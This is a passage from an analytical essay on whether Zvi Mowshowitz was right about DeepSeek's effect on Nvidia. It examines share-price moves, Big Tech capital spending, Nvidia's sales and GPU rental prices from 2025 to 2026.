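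Mowshowitz thought forced selling had deepened the fall. Nvidia's quick rebound is consistent with that, but the smaller recovery in the rest of the chip sector fits less well. Fortune reported that by Tuesday afternoon Nvidia was up over 6%, while the chip index had gained only slightly. If borrowed money had driven the selling across the sector, one would expect a wider recovery once the selling stopped. Bargain-hunting in Nvidia alone explains Tuesday's prices at least as well.

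DeepSeek remains the most likely main cause of the selloff, with Emanuel's essay and worries about export controls contributing. That supports the first half of Mowshowitz's diagnosis, that investors sold because of what they thought R1 meant, but it doesn't show whether they were wrong to sell.

### How Nvidia reacted to DeepSeek's later models

On 28 May 2025 DeepSeek released an updated R1, R1-0528, and Nvidia's shares rose about 4%. If DeepSeek's progress was bad for Nvidia, they should have fallen again. Mowshowitz asked in his June post how this could be, and quoted the writer Gwern, who joked that the rise refuted the original story with exactly as much confidence as one such price rise allows.

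After the market closed on 28 May, Nvidia reported quarterly revenue above forecasts despite the H20 export limits. The same evening, a US trade court ruled against most of Trump's tariffs, which lifted shares generally. Nvidia closed 3.2% higher the next day. Either piece of news would be enough to explain a rise of that size, so the rise is almost no evidence about R1-0528.

The update was also too small to be a good test. DeepSeek described it as a minor trial upgrade. The research group Epoch AI measured its score on GPQA Diamond at 76%, compared with 72% for the original R1, a difference within the margins of error. Mowshowitz himself did not think R1-0528 was especially impressive, and he noted that investors might have bought Nvidia because the release suggested that DeepSeek had nothing better.

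Mowshowitz made a stronger argument in the same post. Hours after the release, hardly anyone had run a full set of independent benchmarks on the new model, though a hedge fund could easily afford to. If a good DeepSeek model could change Nvidia's value by hundreds of billions of dollars, professional investors should have rushed to find out how good this one was. Their indifference suggests that they no longer believed a model could have that effect, and perhaps that many had never examined the question closely. Their indifference doesn't show that they were wrong in January, because they might have learned since then that one efficient model doesn't stop companies from ordering chips.

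Mowshowitz said that R2 would be the more telling event. He said an impressive R2 within a few months would be "a huge deal", while a disappointing one, or a long wait, would suggest that the January panic had been an overreaction. DeepSeek released no model called R2 in 2025. In August it launched V3.1, which can either answer directly or reason at length, so DeepSeek no longer needed a separate reasoning model. V3.2 followed on 1 December, and Nvidia's shares rose a little under 2% that day. Mowshowitz had expected V4 in 2025, but DeepSeek released it on 24 April 2026.

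By his own test, the wait counts in Mowshowitz's favour. But it is evidence about DeepSeek as a competitor, and the threat to Nvidia never depended on DeepSeek staying ahead. DeepSeek had published its methods, so if they reduced the need for chips, they would do so for Google or Meta too.

Nvidia rose more than 4% on the day V4 came out. This looks like a clearer test than R1-0528, but moves of that size are not rare for Nvidia. Investors had also been waiting for V4 for over a year, so it could have moved the price only by differing from what they expected. They may have come to think that better models sell more chips, or been relieved that V4 wasn't better, or the rise may have had nothing to do with V4. No later DeepSeek release set off a selloff on the scale of the first, which is some evidence against the view that January's reaction was a sensible response to efficiency gains in general.

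### Overreaction or wrong-way move

Mowshowitz's stronger suggestion was that Nvidia should have risen on 27 January. The later price can't establish this. If the news justified a 5% fall, to about $135, the stock then had to gain 38% on later good news to reach its price at the end of 2025. If the news justified a rise to $150, it had to gain 24%. Either gain is quite ordinary for a company growing as fast as Nvidia, so the final price doesn't show which move was justified.

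A shorter window leaves less room for other news to affect the price, but that week's prices don't suggest that the stock moved in the wrong direction either. On Tuesday, investors still valued Nvidia at almost 10% less than on Friday. Taken at face value, that indicates that they had overreacted on Monday to news that was in fact bad for the company. Mowshowitz would presumably reply that the market was still wrong on Tuesday, which may be true, but then he can't use the rebound as evidence that he was right.

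His comparison with news of AI hitting a wall doesn't settle the matter, because that news isn't really the opposite of DeepSeek's. Nvidia does best if AI keeps improving and the improvement takes a lot of chips. It can lose if progress stops or takes fewer chips. John Gruber took roughly this view on the day of the selloff in Daring Fireball's *CNBC* (2025), writing that Nvidia was still essential but "just not as essential as everyone thought". He considered the fall a reasonable "haircut" for a company that remained the third most valuable in the world.

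The recovery also doesn't prove that the January price was irrational given what people knew. In a simple example where efficient AI models either halve Nvidia's value or leave the share price at $142.62, a 17% fall is correct if the probability of the halving rises by 34 percentage points. If the bad outcome would destroy 80% of the value, a rise of 21 points is enough. If the bad outcome has a one-in-three chance, the shares will recover two times out of three, even when selling was reasonable.

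Those are still very large changes of mind for one weekend, particularly about a training cost that DeepSeek had published a month earlier. This is a better reason to think investors overreacted than the stock's later performance. It supports buying at $118, and it is also consistent with a justified fall of about 5%. Share prices can't show that the stock should have risen, because that would require evidence that cheaper models increased orders for Nvidia's chips.

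## What capital spending, chip sales and rental prices show

Mowshowitz's prediction that spending on compute would keep rising came true by a wide margin. In early February 2025, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta planned to spend about $325 billion that year, and they spent about $410 billion. By October 2026, they expected to spend at least $720 billion that year. It is much harder to tell whether cheaper models caused any of this. Nvidia's sales don't settle the question, because the company could sell only as many chips as it could get made. Chip rental prices are more informative and support the prediction about demand, though mostly from late 2025 onwards.

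### Spending by the four largest companies

The totals for 2024 and 2025 below come from *Big Tech will spend nearly $700 billion on AI this year* (Goldman, 2026), and the plans for 2025 come from a Bloomberg column in TechCentral. The 2026 figures come from *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), a running tally of the companies' quarterly results.

| Period | Combined capital spending |
|---|---|
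| 2024, actual | just over $200 billion |
| 2025, planned in early February 2025 | about $325 billion |
| 2025, actual | about $410 billion |
| 2026, planned in January 2026 | at least $640 billion |
| 2026, planned in October 2026 | $720–740 billion |
| January to September 2026, actual | over $515 billion |

The 2024 figure is probably too low for this comparison. Fitzgerald's tally, which includes equipment Amazon pays for through long leases, implies about $250 billion. On that basis, spending rose about 64% in 2025, whereas the companies had planned a rise of about 30%.

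The companies spent 26% more than planned, although their plans didn't all cover the same twelve months. Microsoft's $80 billion was for its financial year, which ended in June 2025, so its spending in calendar 2025 includes half of a later and larger budget. This difference can't explain the whole $85 billion gap. For that, Microsoft would have had to spend $165 billion in 2025, and in January 2026 Fitzgerald put its plans for all of 2026 at a little over $140 billion.

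Microsoft said in April 2025 that it was slowing or pausing some early-stage projects, including a $1 billion plan in Ohio. In October 2026 it cut its planned spending by $5 billion because other companies were late in delivering capacity, which suggests scarce supply more than weak demand. Both cutbacks were much smaller than those investors feared in January 2025.

But companies had planned much of the $325 billion before the selloff. Microsoft announced its $80 billion on 3 January 2025, and Meta announced $60–65 billion on 24 January. Stargate, a $500 billion data-centre project led by OpenAI and SoftBank, was announced on 21 January, the day after R1's release. Only Alphabet and Amazon gave their figures after the selloff. Alphabet's $75 billion was well above the roughly $60 billion analysts expected. Amazon gave a quarterly figure that implied about $105 billion for the year. Companies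 don't redraw budgets of this size in ten days, so R1 probably had little influence on these numbers in either direction.

That is enough to reject the fear that DeepSeek would make American companies cut back, at least in 2025. It doesn't show that DeepSeek made them want to spend more, because we don't know what they would have spent without R1. The increases later in 2025 are weak evidence of that, since the same companies also raised their plans by roughly $80 billion during 2026 without a comparable shock. They had many other reasons to spend more in 2025, such as better reasoning models from American labs and the growing use of AI for programming.

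The trend itself may be the Jevons paradox at work, since AI had been getting cheaper for years. *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), an analysis for the chip research company SemiAnalysis, reported that the cost of output as good as GPT-3's had fallen 1,200-fold. Labs had responded to such gains by spending more in total. The same analysis estimated DeepSeek's own spending on servers at about $1.6 billion and reported that the company had ordered many more H20s. On this view, R1 continued a process that had been raising demand all along. That may be right, but models also became more capable throughout, and spending totals can't separate the effect of lower costs from the effect of better models.

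In October 2026, Meta told investors that its AI system Muse should become more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year, yet it raised the bottom of its 2026 spending range by $5 billion in the same results. It described the expected benefit of that efficiency as profit, not as a reason to buy more compute.

The totals are also an imperfect measure of compute. Amazon's cloud business accounted for $51.1 billion of the $78.7 billion the company spent in the third quarter of 2026. About 35% of Google's spending on technical infrastructure that quarter went on data centres, and the rest on servers and networking. Higher prices also account for some of the growth in spending. SemiAnalysis reported in 2026 that memory cost six times as much as a year earlier.

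### Nvidia's sales and margins

Nvidia's quarterly revenue from data centres tripled between the selloff and autumn 2026. The first quarter in this table ended the day before the selloff, and the last is the most recent Nvidia has reported. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the cost of making the products.

| Quarter ending | Data-centre revenue | Total revenue | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|
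| 26 January 2025 | $35.6 billion | $39.3 billion | 73.0% |
| 26 October 2025 | $51.2 billion | $57.0 billion | 73.4% |
| 25 October 2026 | $107.6 billion | $115.8 billion | 74.8% |

These figures measure supply as much as demand. Jensen Huang told investors the GPUs in cloud data centres were "sold out", and Nvidia reserves parts and factory capacity long before it sells the finished chips. Much of its growth in 2025 therefore probably reflects production it arranged before R1 came out.

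Nvidia's margin barely moved, even though Nvidia could have raised its prices if demand jumped while supply was fixed. This fits Mowshowitz's earlier claim that Nvidia charges less than buyers would pay, since such a company's margin would be expected to stay flat during a shortage. The extra money then goes to whoever owns chips and rents them out.

Nvidia's orders with its suppliers are a better guide to the demand it expects. According to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of the company's filing, these commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter. The products Nvidia sold that quarter cost it about $29 billion to make. At that rate, $390 billion would last more than three years, so Nvidia must expect to sell far more chips, pay far more for parts, or both. It forecast revenue of about $130 billion for the next quarter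 and a lower gross margin of 71–72%. More expensive parts could explain the lower margin, so it isn't clear evidence of weaker demand.

The filing also partly supports Mowshowitz's concession about competition. Nvidia's sales to the largest cloud companies were $60.1 billion, about 71% more than a year earlier, while capital spending by the four hyperscalers grew 84% over roughly the same period. The two groups of companies may not match exactly, and spending on buildings or memory could account for the gap. But Google now sells systems built around its own AI chips to other companies, so some loss of share is plausible. Any loss hasn't hurt Nvidia much so far, since sales to its other data-centre customers almost tripled.

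### What it costs to rent a chip

The rent on an old chip usually falls even when demand is growing. Suppose an H100 rents for $3 an hour, and Nvidia releases a chip that does three times the work and rents for $6. Customers can now get an H100's hourly output for $2, so H100 owners have to charge about $2 to keep those customers. This can happen even if the number of customers has doubled. A rising rent on an old chip is therefore a strong sign that people want more compute than they can get.

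The evidence closest to R1 favours Mowshowitz. Patel and colleagues wrote on 31 January 2025 that DeepSeek's models had already affected rents for the H100 and the H200, which has more memory. In their subtitle, they described H100 prices as "soaring". They thought the Jevons paradox was "overhyped", but closer to reality than the idea that the world had too many chips. The effect on rents is plausible because running V3 and R1 at full size took powerful chips.

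This report is better evidence for Mowshowitz's claim than hundreds of billions of dollars of capital spending, because it links DeepSeek's models directly to demand at the right time. However, it covers only a few weeks, when many people were trying the models for the first time and the supply of chips had no time to adjust.

The available price series for the H100 measure different kinds of rental, so only comparisons within a series are safe.

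| Date | Measure | Price per hour |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Silicon Data index | $3.06 |
| June 2025 | Silicon Data index | $2.36 |
| October 2025 | SemiAnalysis, one-year contracts | $1.70 |
| March 2026 | SemiAnalysis, one-year contracts | $2.35 |
| August 2026 | Ornn, cloud rentals | $2.69 |
| September 2026 | Ornn, cloud rentals | $3.28 |

*GPU Cloud Prices Collapse* (Crosley, 2025) quotes Silicon Data figures that show a 23% fall in GPU rental prices over nine months. R1 came out in the middle of that period, so the figures don't show whether rents rose or fell after its release. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips were also arriving, which could explain the whole fall. Still, if DeepSeek pushed rents up in January, the effect was too small or too brief to leave them above their 2024 level by summer.

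Rents stopped falling and began to rise in late 2025. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, the price of a one-year H100 contract rose almost 40% in five months, although most of the industry had expected the H100 to get much cheaper as Blackwell chips became available. Some customers renewed at the rates they had agreed two or three years earlier. When SemiAnalysis looked for 64 H100s or H200s, half the providers it asked had none left. Customers had already booked all the new capacity due to open before August or September 2026.

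The cloud companies gave similar accounts. In early 2025, when Google's and Microsoft's cloud sales fell short of forecasts, they and Amazon blamed a lack of capacity. A shortage is a convenient excuse for slow growth, but the companies kept reporting one after growth picked up. On earnings calls in July 2026, Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said his company was still short of supply, and Amazon's, Andy Jassy, said his would not have enough capacity to meet demand that year. There is little reason to doubt these accounts, since rents for old chips were rising at the same time.

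정 (2026), in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*, reported from Ornn's data that by September 2026 an H100, four years after its launch, cost 22% more to rent than a month earlier. The B200, a Blackwell chip, cost about twice as much to rent. SemiAnalysis has said that Blackwell chips can produce 30 times as many tokens per second on the most demanding models as the previous generation did a year earlier. If that ratio held for every task, hardly anyone would pay half a B200's rent for an H100. Some customers evidently had work that suits older chips, and others couldn't get newer ones.

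The shortage is good evidence that demand for compute outgrew supply, but weaker evidence for the reason Mowshowitz gave. SemiAnalysis attributed the shortage to Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, teams of AI agents, image and video generation, and open models such as GLM and Kimi K2.5. The growth in open models is close to what he predicted. The other uses seem to have grown largely because models gained new abilities.

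SemiAnalysis also called demand "relatively inelastic (for now)", because it thought users were getting back five to ten times what they paid. Inelastic demand would be evidence against the Jevons paradox, since it would mean that use grew because people wanted more AI at any given price. But the remark was about rising prices, and people who keep using AI when its price rises might still use much more of it when the price falls. SemiAnalysis helps AI labs find chips to rent, so it knows this market well but has a stake in it.

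Part of the rise in rents came from limited supply. When memory became expensive, server makers raised their prices by more than their costs had risen, and some data-centre operators delayed or abandoned their plans. That kept chips off the rental market and would have pushed rents up even if demand had not grown.

The shortage may have begun to ease by late 2026. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) found that completed H100 rentals averaged $2.74 an hour in mid-October, up slightly from a month earlier, while the typical advertised price was $3.53. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus that had appeared within weeks. But EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) reports that rents for the H100, H200 and B200 rose in the last week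 of November, and only the B300, the newest of the four chips, got cheaper. Unsold servers would count against the claim that Nvidia can sell everything it makes, but if other companies were holding them, Nvidia had already sold the chips inside.

### Whether the spending will pay

Companies can want chips badly and still lose money on them. The four hyperscalers' free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and capital spending, fell from $209 billion in the year to September 2025 to $62 billion in the year to September 2026. Amazon, Google and Meta each spent more cash than they brought in during the third quarter.

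They have also promised to spend much more. Google alone had $924 billion of future purchase commitments at the end of September, besides $152 billion of leases that had not yet started and other obligations. 财联社's *美股财报季后的思考* (2026) reports that Google, Meta and Microsoft took on almost $900 billion of new AI commitments in a single quarter. According to Jassy, a data centre usually starts earning money about two years after construction is complete.

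Some of the demand comes from companies that don't yet earn enough to pay for what they buy. 金融界's *科技巨头AI投资狂潮 总投入突破1万亿美元* (2026) points out that the return on this investment depends partly on OpenAI and Anthropic raising enough money to honour their computing contracts. Some of that money comes from their suppliers. Google and Amazon, for example, have invested billions in Anthropic, which is also a large customer of theirs. Critics call such deals circular, because the investment returns to the investor as sales. These sales are weaker evidence of demand than sales that customers fund from their own revenue.

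Debt adds to the risk because companies must repay it even if AI earns less than expected. Meta's new commitments in the second quarter of 2026 included $25 billion of borrowing, according to 财联社. The four companies' reported debts also understate their obligations, because much of what they have promised to pay does not yet appear on their balance sheets.

Some evidence points the other way. In the second quarter of 2026, cloud revenue grew 82% at Google, 43% at Microsoft and 37% at Amazon, although OpenAI and Anthropic contributed to that growth. The rise in H100 rents also weakens a criticism by the investor Michael Burry, who argued in 2025 that technology companies were inflating their profits by assuming that AI chips would last too long. Google assumes its servers last six years, which looks less unreasonable now that a four-year-old H100 still rents for around $3 an hour.

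A crash in AI investment would not by itself show that Mowshowitz was wrong about demand in 2025. He predicted that companies would want more compute, and they could want it then and later regret buying it. Telecoms companies wanted fibre-optic cable in the late 1990s, though much of what they laid sat unused for years. His argument would be weaker if the chips bought in 2025 had sat idle, because he expected demand to come from people using AI and not just from companies stockpiling hardware. But in early 2026, customers were struggling to rent even the older H100s.
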